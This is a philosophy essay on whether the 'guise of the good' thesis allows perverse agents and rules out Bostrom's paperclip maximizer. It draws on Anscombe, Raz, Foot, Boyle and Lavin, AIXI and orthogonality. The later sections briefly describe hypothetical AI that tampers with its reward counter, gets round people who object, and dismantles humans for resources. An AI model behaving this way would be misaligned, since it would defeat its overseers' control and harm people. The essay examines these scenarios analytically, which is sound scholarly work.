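Velleman objects that this Satan rejects the good only because he has found fault with it, and pursues evil only as a means to liberty and glory. Velleman calls him "a rather sappy Satan" because he still loves the good at heart. For Velleman, a truly satanic agent wants what he rightly thinks is unworthy of approval.

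Velleman is right that Anscombe's Satan doesn't pursue evil as a final goal, but Anscombe may still be reading Milton accurately. In the poem, Satan immediately adds that through evil he holds "divided empire" with the king of Heaven, which sounds much like a desirability characterisation. Nor does loving liberty make him harmless, since he sets out to ruin the human race. Velleman needs a Satan who, unlike Milton's, would choose evil even if it brought him neither liberty nor power.

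Tenenbaum has observed that Satan isn't drawn to foul food or bad music. If badness as such attracted him, we would expect him to enjoy these as well as the fall of man, so he doesn't seem to want badness in general. But he may still want *moral* evil because it is morally evil, just as a woman can love good music for its goodness and care nothing for good food. Tenenbaum's observation does give Velleman some reason to explain why only this kind of badness appeals to Satan, and rebellion is the obvious answer.

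Defenders can also account for Satan by weakening their thesis. On Gregory's guise of reasons, he only has to believe that evil is a good reason for acting. But he would still want to be justified, if only by contrary standards. Orsi's survey quotes Raz's remark that perverse agents seem to act for reasons "which they acknowledge not to justify the actions".

In *The Guise of the Guise of the Bad*, Tenenbaum argues that the usual replies either weaken the case for the thesis or fail to do justice to perverse motivation. He thinks these difficulties affect only versions that put goodness into the content of what the agent thinks. On the attitude version, Satan can believe that corrupting Adam and Eve is bad and still take it as good in willing it. Tenenbaum compares this with perversity in belief. A man might become more convinced of a theory each time the experts refute it. He believes it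 for a perverse reason, but he still takes it to be true.

This lets Satan be as wicked as Velleman wants him to be. But Velleman already accepts that Satan regards evil as good, if "good" only means "to be brought about". Tenenbaum has to mean more than that by "good" for the two to disagree about Satan.

### Raz's Luciferian

Orsi's survey reports that Raz excluded Satan in earlier work. On that account, Satan deliberately inverts ordinary values. We can understand the inversion, but it doesn't give him reasons, and the non-rational allure of contrariness explains his actions instead. This reply suits a thesis about intention better than one about desire, because someone who feels the allure of evil presumably *wants* evil. It also fits badly with Satan's careful planning, though Raz could say that Satan has reasons for each step but none for the end.

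*The Guise of the Bad* (Raz 2016) distinguishes two claims about acting for the sake of the bad. The *normative version* is that someone can do what she believes to be bad for the reason that it is bad. The *motive version* is that the features that make an action bad can motivate someone who has no false beliefs about them.

The difference matters because people can be unaware of their own motives. Raz describes a man who wants revenge for an injury that someone caused by accident. His desire leads him to believe that the injury was deliberate, so he now thinks he has a reason to retaliate. Raz calls this a masking belief because it hides the man's real motive from him. Such beliefs are hard to reconcile with Raz's own thesis, which requires people to act *because* they believe there is some good in the action. He considers narrowing the thesis to allow for them, but thinks it matters little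 whether he does.

The normative version is a more direct threat. If an action is intentional because the agent believes there is some good in it, the belief that it is bad can't make it intentional. Raz doesn't think it helps to treat the guise of the good as an ordinary generalisation with exceptions, because we would still have to understand how anyone could think that an action's badness made it worth doing.

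Suppose someone says he is doing something because it is bad, without having thought about what a reason is. Raz thinks we have to reinterpret him. Perhaps he enjoys harming his victim, or wants to shock people. But someone else might think about the concept of a reason and want to defy it, as one might want to add one to one without getting two. This agent, whom Raz calls a Luciferian, knows that badness can't be a reason and tries to make it one by choosing it as his reason.

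Raz considers two ways of understanding the Luciferian. On the first, the Luciferian really comes to believe, irrationally, that his choice has turned badness into a reason. If he acts on this belief, the normative version is true, and the guise of the good needs an exception. On the second, he is deceiving himself. The urge to defy explains his action and the belief only masks that urge, so the guise of the good needs no exception.

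Raz concludes that the motive version is true, that the normative version may be true, and that neither contradicts the guise of the good. The last claim is hard to reconcile with his statement that the thesis must be scaled down if the Luciferian is understood in the first way. He presumably counts the Luciferian among the cases of defiance that his thesis already allows.

The Luciferian may not be purely perverse. He wants to break a limit that nobody has broken, which is close to the liberty that Anscombe's Satan values. If he thinks such defiance is worth something, he sees some good in his action. Velleman's man in despair has no such ambition, so Raz's account of the Luciferian doesn't explain him.

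### Whether perversity can last

Sussman thinks that spite and malice are too intelligible for philosophers to rule out. In *For Badness' Sake* (2009), he argues that an intentional action needs a guiding concern, which lets the agent recognise what helps or hinders and adjust as circumstances change. A perverse project can have such a concern, since even someone who sets out to eat excrement could go about it in a structured and discriminating way.

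But people also have to explain themselves to others, who may ask for a justification or offer help. In a passage Orsi quotes from the article, Sussman asks how others are supposed to respond when he tells them he is doing something just because it is bad. If he defends the action, he presents it as an odd kind of good, and it is no longer perverse. If he can't defend it, he will eventually lose sight of his own goal. Sussman concludes that someone can act perversely on occasion but not as a general policy. The guise of the good is then true of agency in general but not of every action.

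This account fits a boy stealing pears one night better than it fits Satan, who sticks to his resolve and has followers. Orsi's survey mentions that Setiya asks whether there couldn't be a thriving community of perverse agents. Its members could advise each other on how to do worse and reproach anyone who acted kindly. Milton's fallen angels, who hold a council to debate their next move, are fairly close to such a community.

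If such a community is possible, perversity isolates its members only from people who don't share it. Sussman could reply that no community lasts without some trust, so the members would have to stop wronging one another or the community would break up. He could also say that if they all justify themselves by the same standard, that standard has become their conception of the good. But on that reply, the shared standard stops them from being perverse, not isolation.

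Orsi argues that even a perverse agent surrounded by ordinary people can be consistent. She can agree that there are reasons against stealing but deny that they are reasons *for her*. She can then say openly that she steals because it is wrong, or lie and say that she steals for fun, which she will like even more if she thinks lying is wrong. Orsi considers perversity socially undesirable rather than incoherent. Others can't hold the perverse agent accountable in the usual way, because she can respond "so what?" when they tell her that she did wrong.

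This defence makes her less useful as a counterexample. If she believes that the wrongness of stealing gives her a reason to steal, she satisfies the guise of reasons. If Raz is right that reasons depend on value, she is also committed to stealing having some value. Orsi allows that a perverse agent may act on the thought that stealing is wrong without judging this to be a reason to steal. Such an agent would be a clearer counterexample, but she would closely resemble Setiya's smoker, who acts on a consideration that he doesn't think favours smoking.

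Marginalisation also needs some standard of healthy agency. When a seagull lays no eggs, its genes can explain the exception. Orsi doubts that rational agents, as such, have natural conditions of this sort. Without them, it is hard to say why Satan is a *defective* agent and not just an unusual one.

### Exceptions and redescriptions

If even one of these people acts purely for the sake of the bad, the guise of the good has exceptions, and only its generic reading can be true.

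Defenders can avoid this by finding a hidden good in every case. Setiya, reviewing Tenenbaum in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, grants that Tenenbaum can describe perverse people without distorting them. Wright defends the thesis in *No Sympathy for the Devil* (2020), but says that its supporters can easily reinterpret problem cases in their own favour. She therefore looks for a general argument, and claims that anyone who deliberated about an action would treat her ground for it as a normative consideration. But Wright also counts considerations *against* an action as normative, so Satan could meet this condition by treating the evil of an act as a consideration against it and then doing it for that reason.

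Taliaferro and Knuths (2023), in *How Sinful Is Sin?*, consider a man who wants to end all human life, including his own. When asked why, he only repeats what he hopes to accomplish. They suggest that he may think human life isn't worth living, or want to punish it, or believe that the Earth would be better off without people. They admit that these suggestions may not persuade everyone, but find it incredible that he simply loves death. If defenders of the thesis may always supply a good that the agent doesn't mention, the thesis doesn't rule out any action, only certain descriptions of why people act.

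A redescription is more convincing if it has consequences we can check. If Augustine stole the pears partly for the company, he shouldn't have been willing to steal them alone, and he says he wasn't. If Anscombe is right about Satan, Satan should lose interest in evil once Heaven commands it, because doing evil would then be obedience. The man with the crockery is the hardest to redescribe. If he were secretly after relief, he should carry on when the smashing starts to cheer him up, but on Velleman's description he would stop at that point.

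## Whether the thesis rules out any goal

Defenders of the guise of the good can find something that appeals to Augustine and Satan, and perhaps even to the man who smashes his crockery. If they can do this for every agent and every goal, the thesis doesn't rule out any goal. Bostrom's paperclip maker is a useful test because it isn't trying to do anything bad, yet its goal seems to have little appeal.

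Someone who thinks that the thesis rules out this goal may have the following argument in mind:

1. Every agent pursues only what is good.
2. A universe full of paperclips is not good.
3. So no agent pursues a universe full of paperclips.

The argument above is valid, but its first premise differs from the guise of the good, which is the thesis that every agent pursues only what *seems good to it* in some respect. Orsi's survey, *The Guise of the Good*, points out that someone can desire "what is in no way actually good" without being an exception to the thesis. If the argument were sound, a similar one would prove that nobody ever drinks dirty water believing it is clean.

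With the correct first premise, the argument needs a different second premise, that a universe full of paperclips could not seem good to any agent in any respect. This is much harder to establish, because it isn't enough to show that paperclips are worthless or that they don't appeal to human beings. One could also repair the argument by claiming that a sufficiently intelligent agent corrects its mistakes about what is good, but that claim is not part of the thesis.

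Whether a universe full of paperclips could seem good to an agent depends on what "good" means. Philosophers have understood the word in at least three ways, with different consequences for the paperclip maker.

### Asking the paperclip maker "Why?"

Suppose that a machine is smelting iron ore and can truthfully answer questions about what it is doing. Assume for now that it is an agent of the kind the thesis describes, since whether any machine could be one is a separate question.

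If we ask why it is smelting ore, it answers that it is making steel. It is making steel to draw into wire, and it is drawing wire to bend into paperclips. So far the chain is as easy to follow as the answers of Anscombe's man at the pump. Then we ask what it wants the paperclips for. If it says that offices need them, then paperclips are only a means, and its final goal is something like tidy paperwork. Bostrom's machine can't say this, because a universe full of paperclips has no offices in it. It might say one of these things instead:

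- The *bare answer* is that it wants there to be as many paperclips as possible, and has nothing to add about what is good about them.
- The *beauty answer* is that paperclips are beautiful, because a single piece of wire, bent three times, can hold a sheaf of paper without glue or a hinge.
- The *kind answer* is that making paperclips is what an agent of its kind does when it is doing well.

### The formal reading

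On the formal reading, "good" stands for the role something has when an agent pursues it, not for a particular feature such as being pleasant or healthy. This role is like that of truth in belief. Tenenbaum's handbook entry, *The Guise of the Good*, calls truth the *formal aim* of belief because a belief is correct only if it is true. Similarly, an intentional action meets its own standard of success only if it really is good.

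We can't tell what an agent's end is from the fact that it takes that end to be good, just as we can't tell what people believe from the fact that they take their beliefs to be true. One person may believe that the Moon is hollow and another that it is solid. On this reading, the bare answer is therefore no obstacle, because the machine takes it to be good that there are more paperclips just by setting out to make them. According to Orsi's survey, defenders of the thesis agree that an agent's own conception of the good can settle what counts as good for these purposes, "with no special restrictions".

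Boyle and Lavin ask for slightly more. They say that "goodness" names the standard for answers to the question "What speaks in favor of doing A?", much as "truth" names the standard for answers to the question whether something is so. To apply this standard, an agent only has to recognise what kind of answer the question calls for. The machine seems able to do this when it chooses between two mines, since it counts a richer seam of ore in favour of one mine and ignores the colour of the rocks. It has more trouble with the question of what speaks in favour of paperclips. A defender of the formal reading can say that the number of paperclips is itself the answer, and that every chain of reasons ends with something that has no further support.

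On the formal reading, the thesis rules out intentionally pursuing a goal without in any sense taking it to be good, but it doesn't rule out any particular goal. Similarly, in Velleman's example, nobody can believe "I am five inches taller than I really am", but people can still believe that they are any given height.

The formal reading differs from Hobbes's view, on which "good" is a name for whatever someone wants, because the formal aim allows the machine to be mistaken. This also keeps the thesis from becoming trivial, as Orsi warns it does if desire is more fundamental than seeing something as good. If a universe full of paperclips isn't good, a machine that creates one has failed by a standard that belongs to its own action, just as someone who believes something false has failed as a believer. But the standard doesn't make the machine impossible, since people often believe false things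 despite the standard for belief.

The formal reading of the thesis doesn't rule out any goal, because it doesn't limit what an agent can conceive of as good. Tenenbaum writes in his handbook entry that the thesis "puts restrictions on what the agent can pursue intentionally", but the restriction applies to how the agent conceives of what she is doing, not to the goal itself. He imagines asking someone why she is pumping water. If she says that it is so that the water can go another mile south, we naturally ask why she wants that. If she says that it will reach children who have no clean water, we don't need to ask. But we would understand her first answer too if she thought that the land to the south was holy and that the water was an offering.

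### The intelligibility reading

Anscombe does set a limit. She writes, in a line that Boyle and Lavin quote, that the good the agent has in mind "must really be one of the many forms of good". So on the intelligibility reading, some descriptions of an end can't show any good in it. The bare answer seems to be one of them, because it gives the number of paperclips the machine wants but not what good it sees in them. In this respect the machine is like the man who just wants a saucer of mud.

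A machine that says it wants paperclips because they are beautiful passes this test, since beauty is a form of good and the machine merely has unusual taste. But a machine that gives no further reason for wanting them might build the same furnaces and leave the universe in the same state. The intelligibility reading therefore rules out at most one way of wanting paperclips, and leaves the goal itself possible.

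Philippa Foot argues that there are limits on what anyone can regard as good. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot* (2018) explains, in "Moral Beliefs" (1959) she criticizes theories on which the speaker's attitude makes a judgement moral, whatever the judgement is about.

Foot begins with pride. Suppose a gardener is proud because she believes her pumpkin has won a prize. If she learns that someone else's pumpkin won, she can't intelligibly go on being proud of winning. What she is proud of must also be some sort of achievement or advantage. It would make no sense for her to be proud of laying one hand on the other three times in an hour without some special background. If she had recently had a stroke, for example, the movement might be difficult and an important step in her recovery.

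Foot thinks that "good" is similar. A man might say it is his duty to clasp his hands three times in an hour, and praise other people for doing it. He has the right attitude, and has it consistently. Foot denies that he is making a moral judgement unless he can connect the clasping with some human good or harm. Without such a connection, she thinks it is logically impossible to regard the practice as morally good.

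A machine that gives the bare answer resembles this man. It may work tirelessly to make paperclips and praise other machines that do the same. If Foot is right, this isn't enough to show that it judges paperclips to be good, so we can't tell what an agent sees as good just from what it promotes and recommends.

However, Foot's condition is too strict for the guise of the good, which isn't only about moral goodness. A man who likes the feeling of clasping his hands sees some good in it even if it does nothing else for anyone. Her condition also refers to *human* good and harm, and it isn't obvious why a non-human agent's conception of the good would have to involve human beings. And a suitable background can make almost any goal intelligible. For example, if it is very hard to bend wire to within a thousandth of a millimetre, each perfect paperclip is an achievement the machine could be proud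 of.

Foot later denied that a rational agent must pursue what is morally good. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, she argued in "Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives" (1972) that moral considerations give reasons only to people with the right desires, such as a desire for other people's welfare. Someone who rejects morality because he sees no reason to obey it can be "convicted of villainy but not of inconsistency". She still held that facts about human life determine what morality requires, and that it is irrational not to care about one's own interests. So by then she thought that a rational agent can pursue goals outside the limits on what can count as morally good.

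Even if the bare answer can't express any conception of the good, it follows only that the machine isn't making paperclips *intentionally*, in the sense the thesis is about. It may still be making them, just as Quinn's man turns on radios although he sees nothing good in doing so.

### Raz on racial purity and alien cultures

Raz discusses people whose reasons for acting have nothing to do with any genuine value. One of them, Brian, is punching and kicking a man in the street. When someone asks why, Brian says the man is a foreigner. When asked why that is a reason, he says it just is, and he has no further thoughts on the subject.

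Raz sees no value in the beating, but he thinks Brian believes there is some. Brian treats his victim's being a foreigner as a reason to hit him. He also recognises other reasons and can work out which should prevail when they conflict. Raz thinks that with enough patience we could find out which evaluative concepts fit Brian's outlook.

Raz then considers a racist who wants to preserve racial purity but doesn't say that purity is valuable. How easily we can attribute such a belief to him depends on how he defends his racism:

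- He may think that racial mixing causes strife, or stops people from developing talents that he believes belong to their race. Then he connects purity with things that really are valuable, though he is wrong about the connection.
- He may treat purity as an ultimate consideration but still care whether it is consistent with genuine values. Raz takes this as evidence that he thinks purity makes his actions worthwhile.
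- He may be indifferent to how purity relates to anything else, and follow fixed rules about which consideration takes priority. Then he never has to weigh one against another, and this evidence is missing.

We could sort paperclip makers in the same way. One machine might want paperclips because it thinks a universe full of them would be free of strife. Another might want them for their own sake but ask whether making them is compatible with keeping its promises. A machine that gives the bare answer and has no other final goal is like the indifferent racist, because it never has to compare the value of paperclips with the value of anything else.

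Raz thinks such agents still satisfy the thesis. He imagines a culture whose reasons for acting use concepts entirely foreign to ours. He can't give an example, because an example we understood wouldn't be foreign enough, and he isn't sure that human beings could have such a culture. But if its members use concepts and sometimes act with independent intentions, his general argument applies to them, and they see some value in what they do. He adds that for their way of life to be a counterexample to the thesis, "we need to understand it".

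Raz says something similar about the Moroccan sultan Moulay Ismail, who supposedly compared his subjects to rats in a basket that would gnaw their way out unless he kept shaking it. Raz admits that he can't understand many of the sultan's actions. He still thinks the guise of the good was true of the sultan, because independent intentions commonly guided those actions.

Raz's reasoning won't persuade anyone who doubts the thesis, because he uses the thesis itself to attribute beliefs for which there may be no other evidence. But it does show how little the thesis excludes if he is right. When an agent's ends baffle us, Raz tells us to conclude that it sees some good we can't identify, not that no such agent exists. If we understand the alien culture too poorly to use it as a counterexample, we also shouldn't declare it impossible.

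Raz is also more permissive than Anscombe, because he allows people to be wrong about which features are good. Someone's being a foreigner is no reason to beat them. Anscombe could perhaps redescribe Brian as wanting to defend his territory, or to feel powerful. If she can't, her requirement implies that Brian isn't acting for a reason. I think that makes the requirement too strong, because Brian plainly has a reason in mind and knows what it is.

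### Whether "unintelligible to us" means "impossible"

Defenders who want to exclude the bare answer therefore need a principle that separates it from the answers they accept. In his survey, Orsi asks whether there are any "principled limits" of this kind. He considers an agent who sees an action as good simply because it suits her desires. She seems to have a conception of the good, even if it makes a poor theory. But whenever she is asked "Why?", she can only say that she wants to, and on Anscombe's view this makes it doubtful that she acts for reasons at all. Orsi wonders why it should be acceptable to see an enemy's destruction as good but not the mere satisfaction of one's desires.

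One possible answer is that a guise of the good must describe the object, not the person who wants it. An enemy's destruction would remove a threat or settle a score, and those are facts about the destruction, whereas "because I want it" only restates the desire. This limit seems principled and would apply to any agent. It would exclude a machine that said it made paperclips because making them was its goal. But it wouldn't clearly exclude the bare answer "there will be more paperclips", which does describe what the machine is after. The trouble with that answer is that *we* see nothing good in more paperclips.

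"We see nothing good in it" could mean that nobody has found the good in it yet, that no human being could find it, or that there is nothing for any agent to find. Only the last would make the goal impossible, and examples such as the saucer of mud show only that human listeners are baffled. A flower that looks plain yellow to us may have ultraviolet markings that attract a bee, and someone who didn't know about ultraviolet light would be wrong to conclude that the flower had no such markings. Kirwin similarly thought that the woman who drinks coffee because she loves Sophocles might understand her own action even if nobody else did.

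One could object that we have no grounds for calling something an agent if we can't make sense of what it wants. Our evidence that people act for reasons is largely that we can follow the reasons they give. This is a serious objection to counting the members of Raz's imaginary culture as agents, since all their reasons are foreign to us. It has less force against the paperclip maker, because we can follow every reason it gives except the last. We understand why it wants ore, steel and wire, and we could predict that it will look for another mine when this one runs out. If intelligible reasons are evidence of agency, we have plenty of evidence that the machine is an agent.

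### The kind-relative reading

Boyle and Lavin also think the thesis needs a principle that determines what counts as seeing something as good. People can see a thing as good because they see it as enjoyable, healthy, profitable, fair, kind or required by duty, and it isn't obvious what these have in common. Without such a principle, we can't say in a principled way whether a strange desire involves seeing something as good. On their account, what is good for an agent depends on what kind of thing the agent is.

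They arrive at this by asking what it is to pursue a goal. They objected that causal theories of action can't specify a desire to act without already mentioning intentional action. For example, if a woman wants to go to the shop and a gale blows her there, she hasn't got what she wanted, because she wanted to go there herself.

Boyle and Lavin's alternative begins with explanations in which a larger activity explains a smaller one. A cat is crouching because it is stalking a bird, or a man is mixing eggs and flour because he is baking a cake. They think such explanations distinguish pursuing a goal from merely undergoing a process. Falling rain passes the treetops, but it doesn't pass them *because* it is falling to the ground or watering the plants. The grammar of these explanations isn't enough to show that something is pursuing a goal. A dryer may shake because it is running its spin cycle,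 but the shaking isn't a means to completing the cycle or a part of it.

Boyle and Lavin argue that the goal of catching a bird can help explain why a cat stalks it, even though the cat hasn't caught the bird and may never catch it. On their view, this doesn't require a future event to cause a present one, because when we say what a thing is doing, we say where it is heading if nothing interferes. What counts as interference depends on the kind of thing it is. Even a bronze sphere rolling down a hill has a tendency that belongs to it as a bronze sphere. Living things have more than tendencies, because their powers aim at definite ends and sustain one another. An animal that eats can heal its injuries, and once healed it can look for more food. By catching birds, cats keep in existence the kind of animal that catches birds.

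If a thing has certain ends because of its kind, it can do well or badly by the standard of those ends. A rosebush that fails to flower in its season is doing badly as a rosebush. Boyle and Lavin don't think this covertly introduces a value judgement, because something that essentially pursues certain ends succeeds or fails by whether it reaches them.

Plants and cats therefore have a good, but this doesn't yet show that anyone acts under the *guise* of the good. A plant grows towards what is good for it. A cat perceives the bird, which is good for it, without thinking that the bird is good. A rational agent can think about its good as such, and Boyle and Lavin argue that it must do so at least implicitly whenever it acts for a reason. The man is mixing eggs in order to bake a cake only if he takes himself to be doing it for that purpose. Since his belief is part of what makes this true,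 he can't first find evidence for it and then believe it. His grounds must instead be considerations that justify mixing the eggs. Because pursuing a goal always depends on the general aims of one's kind, Boyle and Lavin conclude that these grounds must be related in some way to those aims.

This last step seems the least secure. The man might justify mixing the eggs only by his aim of making a cake, and have no view, even an implicit one, about what is good for human beings. Boyle and Lavin accept in a footnote that someone can know a truth without knowing everything it presupposes, so they can't simply infer that he has such a view. They rely on the further claim that a full justification ends with one of Anscombe's desirability characterisations. But the bare answer calls this claim into question, because the machine justifies making wire by the need for paperclips and then stops.

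But if they are right, the full answer to our question is the kind answer, and paperclips could be a real good, not just an apparent one. Imagine an organism on another planet that bends metal into clips and builds its nests with them, as birds do with grass. Clips would be good for this organism in the way that mice are good for a cat, and if it could reason, it would be right to think so.

An alien agent's good could include none of the things human beings care about. In the neo-Aristotelian view that Tenenbaum summarises in *The Guise of the Good*, hunting mice is good for a cat because it is part of a cat's nature. The harm to the mice doesn't make hunting any less good for the cat. An alien agent could similarly achieve its good at our expense without being mistaken about what is good for it.

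Boyle and Lavin's account suggests one limit. A kind's existence normally depends on a balance among its ends, so an organism that turned its whole planet into paperclips, leaving itself nothing to eat, would be doing badly by its own standard. Clips would be good for it only in limited numbers. This limit applies to Bostrom's machine if the machine has to maintain itself as an organism does. Whether machines have a good of their own in this sense is a further question. Even if the limit applies, the thesis requires only an apparent good, so an individual could still pursue clips without limit if it mistakenly believed that more were always better.

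Boyle and Lavin also leave open where the standard for rational agents comes from. It might depend on what it is to be a rational being at all, which they call a Kantian view, or on what it is to be a *human* rational being, which they think is closer to Aristotle's view. On the Kantian view, every rational agent would share at least some goods with us. They say that a life of reason brings goods of its own, such as contemplation, friendship and justice. If no rational being could do without these, a machine that cared only about paperclips would be wrong about its own good. But they don't argue that every rational being needs these goods, and friendship and justice seem to matter mainly to creatures that live among others.

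They also hold that a rational agent can question any particular good, but only by appealing to others. When Thrasymachus and Callicles attack justice in Plato's dialogues, they call the just person's life cowardly and slavish, and so rely on the value of courage and freedom. A machine that recognised no good except paperclips would apparently have no other good to appeal to if it questioned their value.

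### Goodness and actuality

*Good, Actually* (Willows 2022) traces the connection between a thing's good and its nature back to Aquinas and Aristotle. Willows argues that for them the guise of the good was primarily a claim about everything that exists, and that they applied it to plants, planets and internal organs. Modern philosophers usually treat it as a claim about the psychology of desire and intention.

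The argument depends on a theory of change. Anything that changes goes from being *potentially* something to being it *actually*. A seed is potentially a plant, and it will become one by itself unless something prevents it. Bricks and mortar are potentially a house, but a builder has to bring about the change. On this theory, each thing tends towards the full actuality of its own nature. Willows summarises the argument as follows:

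1. All acts are directed towards actuality.
2. Actuality and goodness are identical.
3. So all acts are directed towards goodness.

Human beings need separate treatment because they can set their own ends, and so can mistake an apparent good for a real one. According to Willows, Aquinas and Aristotle discuss human psychology mainly to explain how a general truth about acts can hold of creatures that so often miss the good, not to establish that human beings act under the guise of the good. Willows thinks this also answers Velleman's example of a man in pain who treats his dinner as indigestible without judging that it is. If all desires tend towards the good because of what a desire is, they do so whether or not the person makes any judgement.

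The argument at the start of this section assumed that a universe full of paperclips isn't good. But if goodness and actuality are the same, a paperclip is good in some respect simply because it exists, and wire that becomes a paperclip actualizes a potential it had. Aquinas could still object to the result. In a passage that Willows quotes, he says that it is bad for matter to lack the actuality it ought to have, and turning everything into paperclips would deprive trees, oceans and people of theirs. However, an agent needs to see only *some* good in its end, and on this metaphysics every end has some, including the paperclip maker's.

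The thesis does rule out one kind of goal, the impossible kind. Aquinas says that a complete act of will concerns something good for one to do, and that this can't be something impossible. Willows explains that if the good is actuality, to aim at the good is to aim at what could be actual. So Bostrom's other machine could aim to go on calculating the digits of pi, but not to reach the last one.

Willows also discusses Setiya's concession that acting under the guise of the good may be a necessary truth about *human* nature, though Setiya denies that it belongs to rational agency as such. If Setiya is right, we can't infer from the thesis what a non-human agent can pursue. If Willows's account of Aquinas is right and the metaphysics is true, the thesis does apply to non-human agents, but it applies equally to everything else, including livers and planets, so it can't single out paperclip makers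 as impossible. Willows doesn't try to prove the metaphysics, and accepts that an opponent may see the thesis's dependence on it as a reason to reject both.

The table gives the most that each reading could rule out, and what a defender would have to assume.

| Reading of "good" | What it rules out | What it must assume |
|---|---|---|
| Formal: the role that anything has when an agent pursues it | No end. It rules out only pursuing an end without in any sense taking it to be good. | Pursuing something involves taking it as good, as believing something involves taking it as true. |
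| Intelligibility: one of the recognisable forms of good | At most, wanting paperclips while having nothing to say about what is good about them. | There is a fixed range of forms of good, and an end that we can't place within it could not seem good to any agent. |
| Kind-relative: what suits the nature of the agent | A kind of agent that normally acts without regard to what it takes to be its own good. It doesn't rule out paperclips unless every rational agent must value something incompatible with them. | Agents have natures that set a standard for them, and rational agents represent that standard at least implicitly. |

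## Whether an artificial system is an agent of the kind the thesis describes

The guise of the good is the conditional thesis that if something acts intentionally, it sees some good in what it does. A river that carves a canyon without seeing any good in it is not a counterexample, because a river doesn't act intentionally. A machine that can truthfully explain why it smelts ore and bends wire may well act intentionally, but a machine could make paperclips without being able to explain why it does so.

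Anyone who hopes to show from the thesis that no machine could devote itself to paperclips therefore faces a dilemma:

- If the machine doesn't act intentionally, the thesis doesn't apply to it, and it may still fill the world with paperclips.
- If the machine does act intentionally, the thesis applies, but it requires only that paperclips seem good to the machine in some respect.

A defender might reply that only a system that acted intentionally could fill the world with paperclips. It would have to find ore, get round the people who objected and revise plans that failed, and perhaps only an intentional agent can do all that. This reply doesn't save the argument, because the goal would only have to appear good to the system. But it still matters whether the reply is right, because if it is wrong, the thesis may not apply to machines at all.

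### Steering the world without acting intentionally

Bostrom intended the orthogonality thesis to apply to unfamiliar minds. He warns against treating simple devices as people, as someone does when she says a vending machine is taking a long time to think about her hot chocolate. His thesis is about intelligence, not rationality, so it also covers powerful systems that have no sense of which ends are reasonable.

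Bostrom gives three ways in which orthogonality could still be true even if Hume was wrong and some beliefs about what is good can motivate an agent without desire. An agent might have other desires strong enough to override those beliefs. It might be extremely intelligent without ever acquiring those beliefs. Or someone might build a system so alien that it has "no clear functional analogues" to beliefs and desires, yet pursues whatever goal its builders choose.

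The alien system matters most here because modern versions of the guise of the good are about beliefs, desires and intentions, so they wouldn't apply to a system that had none of these. But Bostrom doesn't show that such a system is possible.

Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, argues that highly intelligent agents with almost any goal can exist. He defines goals informally, by the outcomes an agent reaches from very different starting points. If a system ends up making ice cream in any circumstances, ice cream is among its goals, whatever goes on inside it. He excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as wanting to be less efficient, and goals so complicated that the agent would need years to check what they were.

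Armstrong starts from AIXI, a theoretical design by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. After each action, AIXI receives an observation and a numerical reward. To choose the next action, it assigns a weight to every computer program that could have produced its observations and rewards so far. A program ℓ bits long gets a weight of 2^(−ℓ), so simpler explanations count for more. AIXI then takes the action with the highest expected total reward under this weighted mixture. No real computer could do all this, but computable approximations exist. The same calculation works for any reward, and no step in it concerns whether the reward is worth having.

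Armstrong then argues that efficient machines with arbitrary goals could exist in our universe. He imagines asking an AIXI-like agent with unlimited resources to design an efficient real-world machine that pursues some goal G. If the agent could succeed, such a machine is possible, even though the agent itself isn't. So anyone who thinks that no efficient machine could have goal G must say that the agent would fail, and that a whole society would fail even with vast resources and a million years. They must also say that neither training by reward nor evolution could produce such a machine.

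Armstrong finds these claims extraordinarily strong. His argument puts the burden of proof on his opponents, but someone who already thinks the machine is impossible will expect the designer to fail.

Pursuing a reward also differs from pursuing paperclips. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an article in an online reference work on AI alignment, notes that the computable version of AIXI can care only about its own sensory data, such as the reward signal. If AIXI could raise its reward by tampering with the device that counts its paperclips, it would do that instead of making more paperclips. AIXI is therefore a poor example of an agent that wants paperclips, but it still pursues something worthless with enormous skill, which is enough for the present argument.

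Arbital describes two ways of thinking about a paperclip maker's reasoning that correspond closely to the two sides of the dilemma. In the simpler one, the machine ranks outcomes by how many paperclips they contain, and this ranking plays the role in its reasoning that "better" and "worse" play in ours. On the formal reading of the guise of the good, playing that role may be all that taking paperclips as good requires, in which case this machine satisfies the thesis.

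On the other picture, which Arbital prefers, the machine only answers factual questions, such as how many paperclips would result from a given policy, or which policy would result in a great many. It computes nothing about value, so when it takes people apart for their atoms, it isn't disagreeing with anyone about the value of human life. The thesis then seems not to apply.

It isn't clear that these are two different machines. After answering its factual questions, the machine still has to carry out the policy that leads to the most paperclips, which isn't answering a question. A defender of the formal reading can say that the machine takes paperclips as good when it does this, while an opponent can say that it just runs the policy with the highest number. Both descriptions seem to fit the same program, and they predict the same behavior.

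Arbital makes a similar point about the word "intelligent". If a machine can build a shell of solar collectors around a star, it is no less powerful because some philosophers would define "intelligent" to exclude anything with a pointless goal. Defining "intentional action" so that no machine performs one wouldn't make the machine any less powerful either.

### Acting for a reason

Some philosophers think that machines already act for reasons. *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin 2022) compares two ways of training a system. In supervised learning, the system learns to match examples that people provide. In reinforcement learning, it tries things out and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Both kinds of system learn to respond selectively to their inputs, which is enough for agency by Fred Dretske's criteria. But only reinforcement learning is sensitive to whether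 an output is useful for getting something later, and Butlin concludes that only systems trained this way are agents.

*Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (Butlin 2023) adds that some of these agents, those that use a model of their environment to search ahead, act for reasons. A chess program of this kind works out which positions could follow from each move, estimates how valuable they are, and chooses its move accordingly. Butlin says that such systems act on facts "which count in favour of their actions, given their goals" (quoted in Dung, *Understanding Artificial Agency*).

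This falls short of what the guise of the good requires. Given the goal of winning, the fact that a move wins the queen counts in favour of it. But the program can represent that fact, and act on it, without representing it *as* counting in favour of anything. Setiya thinks human beings can act for reasons in much the same way, so he could accept Butlin's account and take it as support for his own view.

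Dung also thinks Butlin's condition is too weak for intentional action. He worries that, without a further condition, calculations in the brain's motor system would count as intentional, although the person can neither reflect on them nor experience them. He proposes that a system acts intentionally if it has beliefs that it can combine with different motives and revise in light of evidence, and if it can also reflect on its reasons *as reasons* and endorse or reject them. He leaves open whether a system could act intentionally without meeting this standard. If it could not, Raz's Johnny, who slaps the bathwater because he is a fish, might not be acting intentionally either.

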